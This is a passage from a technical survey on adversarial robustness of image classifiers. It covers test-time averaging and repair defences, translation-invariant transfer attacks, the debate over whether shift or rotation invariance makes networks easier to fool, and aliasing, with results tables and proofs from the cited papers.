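Averaging the class scores over transformed copies is easier to test than taking a vote, because the average has an ordinary gradient. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, averaged over the image, its flip and several crops, each padded with zeros and moved by up to four pixels. They fixed the crops in advance, so the defence involved no randomness. They then tested the complete defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

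| Network | Limit | Alone | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 2/255 | 16.2% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 2/255 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (TRADES) | 8/255 | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (best network tested) | 8/255 | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 16/255 | 4.2% | 6.4% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks gained about 2 points on average. TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, gained 2.4 points, 1.7 of them from the flip alone. For most of these networks, Pérez and colleagues report the best of several sets of transformations, which may slightly overstate the gains. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network gained much more, but only against attacks held to a quarter of the usual limit. At the usual limit of 8/255, ordinary networks typically classify about 0% of attacked images correctly.

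These results pass the checks that Lindqvist's adaptive test fails. Gradient attacks lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did. Increasing the attack steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy only from 51.5% to 51.4%, so the attack had converged. At a limit of 64/255, accuracy fell to 0.01%, as any classifier's should when perturbations are large enough.

Averaging also helped two defences based on randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average certified radius by about 10% for one and 7% for the other at the highest noise level tested. A weak attack cannot explain this gain, because the radius comes from a proof.

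Averaging a linear score over flips can help by moving an image farther from the decision boundary. This distance is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. In the two-pixel example, the weights (3, −1) have a norm of 3.16, so the image (1, 1) lies 0.16 from the boundary. Averaging over the flip changes the weights to (1, 1), with a norm of 1.41, but leaves this image's score at 0.5, so the distance grows to 0.35. Averaging over flips cannot increase the norm of the weights, because a flipped weight vector has the same norm as the original. It removes the antisymmetric part of the weights, which an attacker could otherwise exploit, but leaves the symmetric part.

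The benefit depends on how the network was trained, and averaging over kinds of views that were absent from training can lower accuracy under attack. All the networks in the table were trained with flips and crops. Pérez and colleagues also trained a TRADES network without crops. Its accuracy under attack was 48.6% without averaging and 41.4% when they averaged over four crops.

### Repairing the image until its copies agree

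Some defences change the image before classifying it. They transform the image in several ways, measure how much the network's outputs differ, and adjust the pixels to reduce that difference, using gradient steps like those in a PGD attack.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each test image. Two of them rely on agreement between transformed copies of the image. The paper tested both on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

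| Defence | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated | Network without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and others, 2020 | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times longer |
| Mao and others, 2021 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times longer |

The 2020 defence adjusts the image until two altered copies get similar class scores. Its designers tested it with FGSM images made for the undefended network. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with BPDA. They averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images the adjustment produces, so that each one moved towards a wrong label.

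The 2021 defence uses a second network meant to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same image and different descriptions to other images. The attack left the defended network slightly less accurate than the undefended one. To save memory, Croce and colleagues processed 50 images at a time instead of 512, so the defence had fewer images to compare. The defence's designers later objected that this had weakened it. But with the smaller batch, the defended network was still 67.0% accurate against attacks made for the undefended one, close to the 67.8% in the original paper, so the batch size may not have mattered much.

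The same group then tried equivariance instead. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computes a feature map F(x) for the image and F(gx) for each transformed copy, then undoes the transformation on F(gx). If the network is equivariant, the result, g⁻¹F(gx), should match F(x) at every position. The defence adjusts the image in 20 steps to increase the total similarity between F(x) and g⁻¹F(gx) over eight transformations: four changes of size, two small rotations, a flip and a change of colour.

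Matching whole maps gives the defence many more comparisons than matching one label or one averaged description. A map of 100 by 100 positions provides 10,000. This is particularly useful in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and its output should move with the image. The table compares the method with a version that averages the features over all positions and matches the averages. The ImageNet figures are accuracies. The figures for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 0 to 100. The attacks had a limit of 4/255.

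| Network | Attack | No repair | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarial training | none | 51.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | PGD | 26.5 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | BPDA | 26.5 | 28.9 | 30.4 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | none | 58.3 | 33.8 | 38.0 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | PGD | 1.3 | 14.5 | 30.8 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | BPDA | 1.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 |

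In the PGD rows, the attacker does not know about the repair. BPDA removed almost two thirds of the gain on Cityscapes and about a third on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues also tried an attack that fools the network while keeping the feature maps in agreement, but it did barely better than ordinary PGD. They argue that the attacker faces a dilemma, because preserving agreement weakens the attack. But BPDA did more damage without that extra goal, which fits the advice of Tramèr and colleagues to leave out extra loss terms unless they are necessary.

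Even the BPDA figures may be too high. On Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues ran the attack for only 10 steps, whereas Croce and colleagues used 1,000 against the 2020 defence. Mao and colleagues also used the simple form of BPDA, which ignores the intermediate images. Croce and colleagues' evaluation came too early to include the equivariance method.

It is also unclear whether the repair works, as its designers claim, by restoring equivariance that attacks break. On Cityscapes, their similarity score was 0.69 for clean images, 0.45 for attacked ones and 0.71 after the repair. On ImageNet, it was 0.539 for clean images and 0.538 for attacked ones, so there was almost nothing to restore, yet the repair still raised accuracy. Adding random noise instead of using the repair raised accuracy from 26.5% to 28.0%, even under BPDA, so part of the benefit may come simply from disturbing the perturbation.

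In a Cityscapes test using one type of transformation at a time, the overlap score was 26.0 with resizing, 20.5 with flips, 17.0 with rotations of up to 15 degrees and only 8.6 with rotations of 90 degrees or more. Segmentation networks are not equivariant to large rotations even on clean images, so disagreement after such a rotation is weak evidence of an attack.

In a segmentation test, the repair took 1.65 seconds per image, about a hundred times as long as the network alone. Mao and colleagues suggest running it only on images that a detector has flagged, which would also protect accuracy on clean images. An attacker could then target the detector too, since an image that gets past it is never repaired.

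### Attacks on unknown networks

A defender might accept that attackers who know the defense will beat it, and so try to keep the network and its transformations secret. Attackers can respond by making perturbations that fool their own networks and hoping these also fool the defender's. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of fine detail is unlikely to work on a different network, so attackers benefit here too from perturbations that tolerate shifts.

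An attacker could use EOT and maximise a weighted sum of the losses over many shifts. By the chain rule, the gradient of this sum is

Σ w(s) · Tₛ⁻¹ ∇L(Tₛx'),

where Tₛ shifts the image by s and w(s) is the weight of that shift. Computing it directly takes one run of the network for every shift. For shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, that means 225 runs per step.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* replaces all of these with one run. If ∇L(Tₛx') is close to ∇L(x') for small shifts, the sum becomes a weighted average of shifted copies of a single gradient. This average is a convolution, so the attacker computes the gradient once, blurs it with a small filter and takes the usual step. In an exactly invariant network, the gradient would instead move with the image. Moving it back would give the same gradient for every shift, so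 averaging would not blur it.

To see what the blur does, suppose the gradient over four pixels, joined in a circle, is (2, −1, 2, −1). FGSM would change the pixels by (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε), which raises a linear loss by 6ε. On a second network whose gradient is the same but shifted by one pixel, this perturbation lowers the loss by 6ε. Blurring the gradient with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 gives 0.5 at every pixel, so the attacker raises all four by ε. This raises the loss by only 2ε, but on both networks.

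The most successful version combined the blurred gradient with a method that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, much like Xie and colleagues' defence. Its images, generated on four ordinary networks, fooled eight defences of that period 82% of the time on average.

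## Does shift invariance make a network easier to fool?

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can make a network easier to fool. They prove this for a very simple task and report experiments in which less shift-invariant networks resist pixel perturbations better. We might have expected the opposite, because averaging scores over flips and crops made most of the networks in the previous section slightly harder to fool, and a network that is fully invariant to circular shifts in effect averages over every position.

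### A white dot and a black dot

The task has two classes with one training image each. Both images are grey (0) except at one pixel, which is white (1) in the first image and black (−1) in the second. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold.

A classifier that doesn't have to be shift invariant does best by using only the pixel with the dot. The margin, here the gap between the two classes measured perpendicular to the decision boundary, is then 2. Each image is at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary, so an attacker has to erase the dot to change the label.

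A shift-invariant classifier must give the dot the same label at every position. Singla and colleagues prove that the best such linear classifier uses only the image's mean brightness, and that the margin falls to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, this is about 0.07. Lowering every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, which no viewer would notice, makes the classifier mistake the white dot for a black one.

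The proof compares scores with their average over all shifts. Let w be the weights, scaled to an L2 norm of 1, and let m(x) be the sum of the values in x divided by √d.

1. Over all d circular shifts of an image x, every pixel meets every weight exactly once. The average score is therefore m(w) · m(x).
2. The lowest score among the shifted white dots cannot be above their average, and the highest score among the shifted black dots cannot be below theirs. The gap between the classes is therefore at most m(w) · (m(white) − m(black)).
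3. The largest possible value of m(w) is 1, which requires all the weights to be equal. Shifts then leave the score unchanged, so the gap is exactly m(white) − m(black).

For the two dots, m is 1/√d for one and −1/√d for the other, which gives the margin of 2/√d. The argument also covers classes with many images. A linear classifier can separate all their shifted copies only if every image in one class is brighter on average than every image in the other.

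Singla and colleagues extend the result to infinitely wide networks with two layers. Such a network behaves like kernel regression, which scores a new image z by its similarity k(z, x) to each training image. With only two training images, x and −x, the score is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). For a fully connected network with ReLUs, the similarity is

k(z, x) = (1/π) · (2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ),

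where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of z·x and changes φ to π − φ. The sine terms cancel and the difference is 2 z·x, so the network looks only at the pixel with the dot. In a convolutional network that averages over positions, the similarity is the average of k over all pairs of patches from the two images. The difference is then proportional to the sum of the pixels in z times the sum of the pixels in x, so only the mean brightness of z matters.

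Networks of ordinary width behaved the same way. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label needed an L2 distance of about 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

The distance in this example is this small because the network combines shift invariance with an average, not because of invariance alone. Suppose a network computes one feature map for white, ReLU(x), and one for black, ReLU(−x). If it subtracts the average of the second map from the average of the first, the result is the mean brightness, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. On MNIST-sized images, the white dot then lies 0.036 from the boundary. If the network subtracts the maximum values instead, it is just as invariant to shifts, but the attacker has to lower the dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, a distance of 0.71 for an image of any size.

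### Do real networks show the effect?

Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with exactly shift-invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. After a random shift, the fully connected networks gave the same label to only 16% to 21% of images. Both kinds of network had similar accuracy on clean images, but the fully connected ones were more accurate under PGD attacks, especially with large perturbations.

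A more controlled experiment varied the shift invariance of a single design. Each network had 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one. Circular padding lets the filters slide over the image, and the network averages their responses over all positions.

| Padding, in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
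|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency under shifts | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

With 27 pixels of padding, every filter would cover each of the 28 possible shifts in each direction exactly once. A padding of 28 repeats one of them, which probably explains why consistency stays below 100%. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust. All the networks have the same number of weights, so this is the best evidence for the effect on real images. But the padding also changes how much averaging the network does, and the dot example shows that averaging can be harmful by itself.

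The comparisons between larger networks point the same way. In each row of the table, the less consistent networks resisted PGD better.

| Dataset | Less consistent networks | More consistent networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | sparse fully connected network 29.2%, AlexNet 34.8% | five ResNets, all above 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet 78.1% | other convolutional networks, all above 85% |
| ImageNet | transformers ViT-B/32 78.1% and ViT-B/16 83.5% | two large-scale pretrained ResNets, 87.2% and 88.3% |

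These networks differ in much more than shift invariance. AlexNet and the fully connected network were less accurate than the ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 images, and less accurate networks are often more robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, and found that networks designed only for accuracy were less robust. AlexNet also has fewer layers and larger filters than a ResNet. Singla and colleagues rule out batch normalisation as the whole explanation, because AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks that lacked it.

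The transformer comparison has a similar problem. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) trained both kinds of network under matched conditions and found that transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks. Convolutional networks were similarly robust when trained with the transformers' recipes. Transformers are also not always less consistent under shifts. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, DINOv2's predicted label changed less often than ResNet50's.

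The attacks were also fairly weak. Singla and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps from one random starting point, so some networks may seem more robust than they are because PGD needs more steps or starting points to fool them.

### Why invariance can also help

Singla and colleagues also found a case in which the convolutional network was more robust. They made two artificial datasets of one-dimensional signals, each signal with 2,000 values. In the first, each class contained n random signals at right angles to one another. In the second, one class contained pure sine and cosine waves with an odd number of cycles, and the other contained those with an even number. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example.

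| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

They suggest that the number of dimensions makes the difference. The shifted copies of a random signal point in up to 2,000 independent directions, and an invariant network must give all the copies the same label. But every shifted copy of a wave is a combination of one sine and one cosine, so invariance adds no new directions.

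A third dataset suggests that extra dimensions do harm only if they also narrow the margin. Singla and colleagues gave all the signals in a class a shared component, which kept the classes apart however many signals there were. Raising n from 50 to 200 lowered the fully connected network's average distance from 0.106 to 0.060 without a shared component, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with the strongest one.

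Averaging a linear classifier's score over flips or shifts of the image makes the classifier invariant, which can make it harder or easier to fool. With the earlier two-pixel classifier, 3a − b − 1.5, averaging over flips moved the image (1, 1) farther from the boundary because it reduced the norm of the weights but left the score unchanged. With a classifier that looks only at the pixel with the white dot, averaging over shifts reduces the score by a larger factor than the norm, so the image moves closer to the boundary.

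| | Image (1, 1), averaged over flips | White dot, averaged over all d shifts |
|---|---|---|
| score | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 1/d |
| norm of the weights | 3.162 → 1.414 | 1 → 1/√d |
| distance to the boundary | 0.158 → 0.354 | 1 → 1/√d |

The white dot's score depends entirely on one position. Averaging spreads the weight over d positions (784 on MNIST), which reduces the score by a factor of 784 but the weights' norm by a factor of only 28.

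For the waves, this explanation has to be nonlinear. A linear shift-invariant score depends only on the mean of its input, which is zero for every wave, so it can't separate them. A convolutional network can instead apply a filter that responds to a particular frequency, pass the output through a ReLU, and average the result. This average measures the strength of the wave wherever it starts. Since the starting point is irrelevant to the class, the network becomes less sensitive to its input without losing the information it needs to classify the wave.

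The margin theorem therefore does not predict how shift invariance affects networks that classify photographs. Classes of photographs rarely differ in mean brightness alone, and a deep network can compute many other features that do not change under shifts.

### Waves that fool many images

Shift equivariance also affects which perturbations disturb a network most. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of its input. Adding shifted copies of a wave gives another wave of the same frequency, so a convolution can change only the wave's strength and position.

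The report's earlier filter, with weights (−1, 2, 0), shows this on a circle of four pixels:

- A constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) stays (1, 1, 1, 1).
- The slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (2, −1, −2, 1), which is the same wave, 2.24 times as strong and moved by a fraction of a pixel.
- The fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (3, −3, 3, −3), three times as strong.

Among perturbations with the same L2 norm, the fast wave therefore changes this layer's output the most. Stacking such layers multiplies their factors, so two copies of the filter amplify the fast wave ninefold.

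*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) proves that the most sensitive direction of any stack of linear convolutional layers is a single wave, provided the borders wrap around and the stride is one. The wave can have a different strength in each colour channel. A larger stride makes some frequencies indistinguishable, so the most sensitive direction becomes a combination of those few waves. In a fully connected network, the most sensitive direction can be any pattern.

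A linear layer responds to a perturbation in the same way whatever image it is added to, so one wave could disturb many images. Shifting the wave also doesn't change how strongly the layer responds. With ReLUs, both statements are only approximately true, but Tsuzuku and Sato found that they hold well enough for an attack. The attacker adds a wave of one frequency to every image. Two whole numbers specify the frequency, the cycles across and down the image, so the attacker can try many frequencies and keep the one that changes the most labels. The attack needs only the network's predicted labels.

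For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used one frequency for all four networks. The table gives the share of images whose label changed.

| Perturbation | Limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| single wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| best earlier universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
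| single wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

The single wave changed fewer labels than the earlier universal perturbations, which came from a lengthy optimisation, but many more than noise of the same size. On CIFAR-10, waves limited to 10/255 changed between 51% and 82% of labels, depending on the network. But on MNIST they changed fewer than 1% of labels for three of the four networks, even with a limit of 30/255.

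Fully connected networks had no comparable weak frequencies on most datasets, which supports the idea that convolution causes them. This does not show that fully connected networks are robust in general, because the test used only waves, and other patterns may affect them more.

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, found that on CIFAR-10 and other datasets with useful fine detail, ordinary attacks on convolutional networks with small filters produced higher-frequency perturbations than attacks on networks with image-sized filters. A small filter necessarily responds to a wide band of frequencies, which makes it easier for a network to pick up fine detail. Sharing weights across positions also mattered, because networks with equally small filters but separate weights at each position had a weaker preference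 for high frequencies.

Caro and colleagues tested this preference directly by hiding a faint high-frequency signal for the correct class in every CIFAR-10 image. The signal raised the accuracy of a three-layer linear network with small, shared filters from 42.5% to 98.5%. With separate weights at each position, accuracy rose only from 42.2% to 54.7%, and with image-sized filters it hardly changed.

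These findings concern which kind of perturbation works, not how large it must be. An earlier version of the study, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), reports that larger filters or transformers reduce the preference for high frequencies "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". Networks are also not always most sensitive to high frequencies, since the ImageNet networks that Tsuzuku and Sato tested were most sensitive to low and middle ones.

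### Does removing aliasing help?

Aliasing breaks shift invariance, and it may also help attackers. Suppose an attacker adds the fine pattern (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε) to a row of pixels. A layer that keeps every second position turns it into (+ε, +ε), a uniform change in brightness. A viewer would hardly see the original pattern, but the next layer receives the same values as if the whole row had become brighter. Blurring with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 before subsampling removes the pattern completely.

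Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) use a similar example in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* to argue that attacks partly exploit aliasing. They added blurs around the subsampling and nonlinear steps of ordinary classifiers. They also added a constant to each feature map, where necessary, so that the ReLU sets no more than 40% of the values to zero. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an L-infinity limit.

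| Network | Clean images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| blur on the input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| adversarial training, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

The changes helped considerably against small perturbations but gave little protection at the usual limit of 8/255. Adding them to adversarial training did not help against this attack, but it did help against L2 attacks, which the training had not used. The changes also lowered accuracy on clean images, by 18 percentage points on TinyImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested only gradient attacks, with 20 steps for PGD. They argue that the gradients cannot be masked, because the network trains normally with them,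 but an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better check.

Much of the benefit may come from the modified ReLU. On the ResNet-50, blurring alone was significantly less effective than blurring combined with the modified ReLU. The modified ReLU reduces aliasing, but it also makes the network closer to linear, so these results don't isolate the effect of aliasing.

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, changed only the subsampling. Their layer computes the frequencies in a feature map, removes those that the coarser grid cannot represent, and converts the rest back into a smaller map. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD only from 7.2% to 10.0%, even with perturbations limited to 1/255. They conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust.

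The layer made a much larger difference in adversarial training with FGSM, which takes relatively little compute. Networks trained this way often learn to resist FGSM's single step but have almost no resistance to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. After this training, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.0% for the ordinary ResNet-18, 0.1% for a version with Zhang's blur, and 36.7% for the version with alias-free subsampling. In this case, the robustness came from the training, and removing aliasing kept that training from failing.

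*Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) reports that networks made robust by adversarial training also have less aliasing. This does not show that aliasing caused the original weakness, because the training may reduce both separately.

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, looked for aliasing during an attack. In a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, aliasing affected about half of the frequency components after subsampling, and the share was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The PGD attack increased it only slightly, so they doubt that aliasing is the main weakness attacks exploit. But they counted the affected components without measuring their influence on the prediction, and an attack could do great damage through components that were already aliased.

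Some studies of alias-free networks use "adversarial robustness" to mean robustness to shifts. In one of Michaeli and Soudry's tests, the attacker could choose any circular shift of up to six whole pixels in each direction. This lowered the accuracy of their two ordinary transformers by 25% and 14% in relative terms, and that of the alias-free versions by at most about 2%. Such tests do not measure robustness to pixel perturbations.

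Alias-free subsampling removes one of the main causes of shift sensitivity, so it should lower robustness if shift invariance generally makes networks easier to fool. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested alias-free subsampling and a new version that also suppresses the ripples created by a sharp frequency cut-off. They used four architectures with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy under APGD, an automatically tuned form of PGD.

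| Architecture | Ordinary subsampling | Alias-free | Alias-free, ripples suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Alias-free subsampling raised accuracy under attack on two architectures and lowered it on the other two. With the ripples suppressed, accuracy was higher than with ordinary subsampling on three of the four. The differences are small and mixed, whereas the dot example would suggest a consistent drop.

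## Do rotation-equivariant networks resist pixel perturbations better?

Experiments have given conflicting results. Kamath and colleagues found that networks became easier to fool with pixel perturbations as they became more invariant to rotation. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that building in rotation symmetry made a network almost as robust as adversarial training did. The first result probably has more to do with training on rotated images than with symmetry itself, and the second was measured with attacks that may have been too weak.

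### Training on wider rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues give the fullest account of the trade-off in *Can we have it all?*, the later conference version of *You can't have it all*. They trained ordinary networks, and versions with group convolution, on images rotated by random angles up to a maximum, which they varied from 0 to 180 degrees. They then measured each network's consistency under random rotations and the share of unrotated images that kept their label under PGD.

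Training on a wider range of rotations raised consistency, but PGD then changed more of the predicted labels, both with and without group convolution. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a limit of only 2/255 changed more than half of the labels predicted by a VGG16 trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees. On MNIST, widening the range from 0 to 180 degrees lowered an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.3 from about 65% to 20%. The average L2 distance to the decision boundary, estimated with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to less than 4.

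They also found the reverse effect. Adversarial training with larger perturbations made networks less consistent under rotations and shifts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The table gives their accuracy figures for an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The rotations were random, up to 180 degrees in either direction. The PGD attacks used unrotated images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | Rotated images | PGD |
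|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| rotated images | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| adversarial, on rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| rotated images first, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adversarial training hardly changed accuracy on rotated images, even though accuracy on clean images fell by 13 points. The case for the reverse effect therefore depends on the consistency measurements.

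Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 25 points. An image that the network already misclassifies cannot count as robust, so some of the loss under PGD may come from the drop in clean accuracy. Dividing accuracy under PGD by clean accuracy shows roughly what share of the correct answers stay correct under attack.

| Network and adversarial training | Without rotations | With rotations |
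|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PGD | 56% | 60% |
| ResNet18, PGD | 57% | 58% |
| VGG16, TRADES | 59% | 48% |
| ResNet18, TRADES | 62% | 53% |

Rotations made the correct answers more fragile with TRADES training but not with PGD training, so the trade-off depends partly on the training method.

A weak attack doesn't explain the pattern. In *Can we have it all?*, allowing PGD up to 100 steps instead of 10 lowered the VGG16's accuracy from 45.1% to 43.3% without rotations and from 33.1% to 32.7% with them.

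The order of training also matters. When Kamath and colleagues retrained an adversarially trained network on rotated images, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero. When they trained on rotated images first and adversarially second, the network was robust to PGD but lost its accuracy on rotated images.

The best compromise, in the last row of the first table, starts with a network trained on rotated images and then makes both tasks harder in stages, raising the largest rotation from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees while raising the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. This beat the simple combination of rotations and adversarial training in all three columns, so the simple combination had not reached the limit of what a VGG16 can do. The staged version was still well behind the specialised networks on their own tasks.

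These experiments vary the amount of rotation in the training data, not the network's built-in symmetry. Even the networks with group convolution relied on augmentation, and the one for MNIST ends in fully connected layers, so its design does not guarantee invariance even to quarter turns. Wider rotations also give a network of the same size a harder task, and the fall in clean accuracy from 92.9% to 85.0% suggests that this difficulty itself hurts performance.

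Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam also studied universal perturbations in *On Universalized Adversarial and Invariant Perturbations* (2020). Their method attacks a few images separately, finds the direction that these attacks have most in common, and adds a perturbation in that direction to every image. It fooled networks with group convolution more often as training on a wider range of rotations made them more invariant.

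Exact invariance would make some shared perturbations effective on more orientations of an image. Suppose a perturbation looks the same after a quarter turn. If it fools an exactly invariant network on one image, it must also fool the network on the other three orientations of that image, because the perturbed images are rotated copies of one another. This doesn't show that the perturbation will work on other images, so it can explain at most part of the finding.

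### Does the theorem prove a trade-off?

Kamath and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

- x₀ equals the correct label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise.
- Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 2/√d or −2/√d. The means follow a fixed pattern of signs for one class and the opposite pattern for the other.

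A rotation shifts the weak features in a circle but leaves x₀ in place, like the pixel at the centre of a turning image. An attacker may change each feature by up to 4/√d, which is enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class, but too little to change the sign of x₀ if d is greater than 16.

The version of February 2021 considers a classifier whose accuracy is at least 1 − η under every permitted attack. It proves that the classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at most

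1 − (m/d) · (1 − ηp/(1 − p)),

where m is the size of the smallest rotation. For half turns, m is d/2. Kamath and colleagues point out that as p approaches 1/2 and η approaches 0, this bound approaches 1 − m/d, which for half turns is no better than guessing. They take this to mean that a very robust classifier must do badly on rotated inputs.

But no classifier can approach that limit:

1. The proof shows that accuracy on the original inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p).
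2. Leaving the input unchanged is one of the permitted attacks, so accuracy on the original inputs is also at least 1 − η.
3. Both can be true only if 1 − η ≤ ηp/(1 − p), which simplifies to η ≥ 1 − p.

When p is close to 1/2, η must therefore be at least about 1/2. The formula is correct, but the case that makes it look dramatic, with p close to 1/2 and η close to 0, cannot occur.

The conference version replaces this theorem in its main text. The new one has two halves, one for robust classifiers and one for classifiers that do well on rotated inputs. Both follow from a single inequality,

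A + ((1 − p)/p) · S ≤ 1,

where A is the accuracy under attack and S is the accuracy on rotated inputs. The reason is that an attack makes all the weak features misleading. In a share 1 − p of cases, x₀ is misleading too, and the attacked input then looks exactly like a normal input from the other class. A classifier that gets the normal input right must get the attacked one wrong.

This version describes a real conflict when p is close to 1/2. If p = 1/2, then A + S ≤ 1, so a classifier that is right on 90% of rotated inputs can be right on at most 10% of attacked ones. But the half about robust classifiers still requires η ≥ 1 − p. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* also still includes the old bound as a separate theorem, along with the remark about the empty limit.

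The conflict weakens as p grows. If a classifier reads only x₀, no permitted attack changes its answer and no rotation moves x₀, so A and S both equal p. At p = 0.9, it is right 90% of the time in both tests. No classifier can do better than p under attack, so this one is as robust as possible for this task, and it is also perfectly invariant to rotation. This is consistent with the theorem because the tradeoff is between robustness and accuracy on rotated inputs, and an invariant classifier can still be inaccurate.

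### When the rotation hides the strong feature

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a stronger conflict on a similar task. The important difference is that the spatial attacker can move the strong feature. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can put it in any of 49 positions.

A classifier that reads the strong feature at its usual position resists small pixel perturbations, but the spatial attacker can move a weak feature there instead. A classifier that averages the weak features doesn't depend on their order, so it resists the movement. But a small change to every weak feature, all in the same direction, reverses its answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average of the two error rates is at least

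1/2 − O(1/√N),

where N is the number of possible positions and the last term shrinks as N grows. With many positions, no classifier can do much better than guessing against both attacks.

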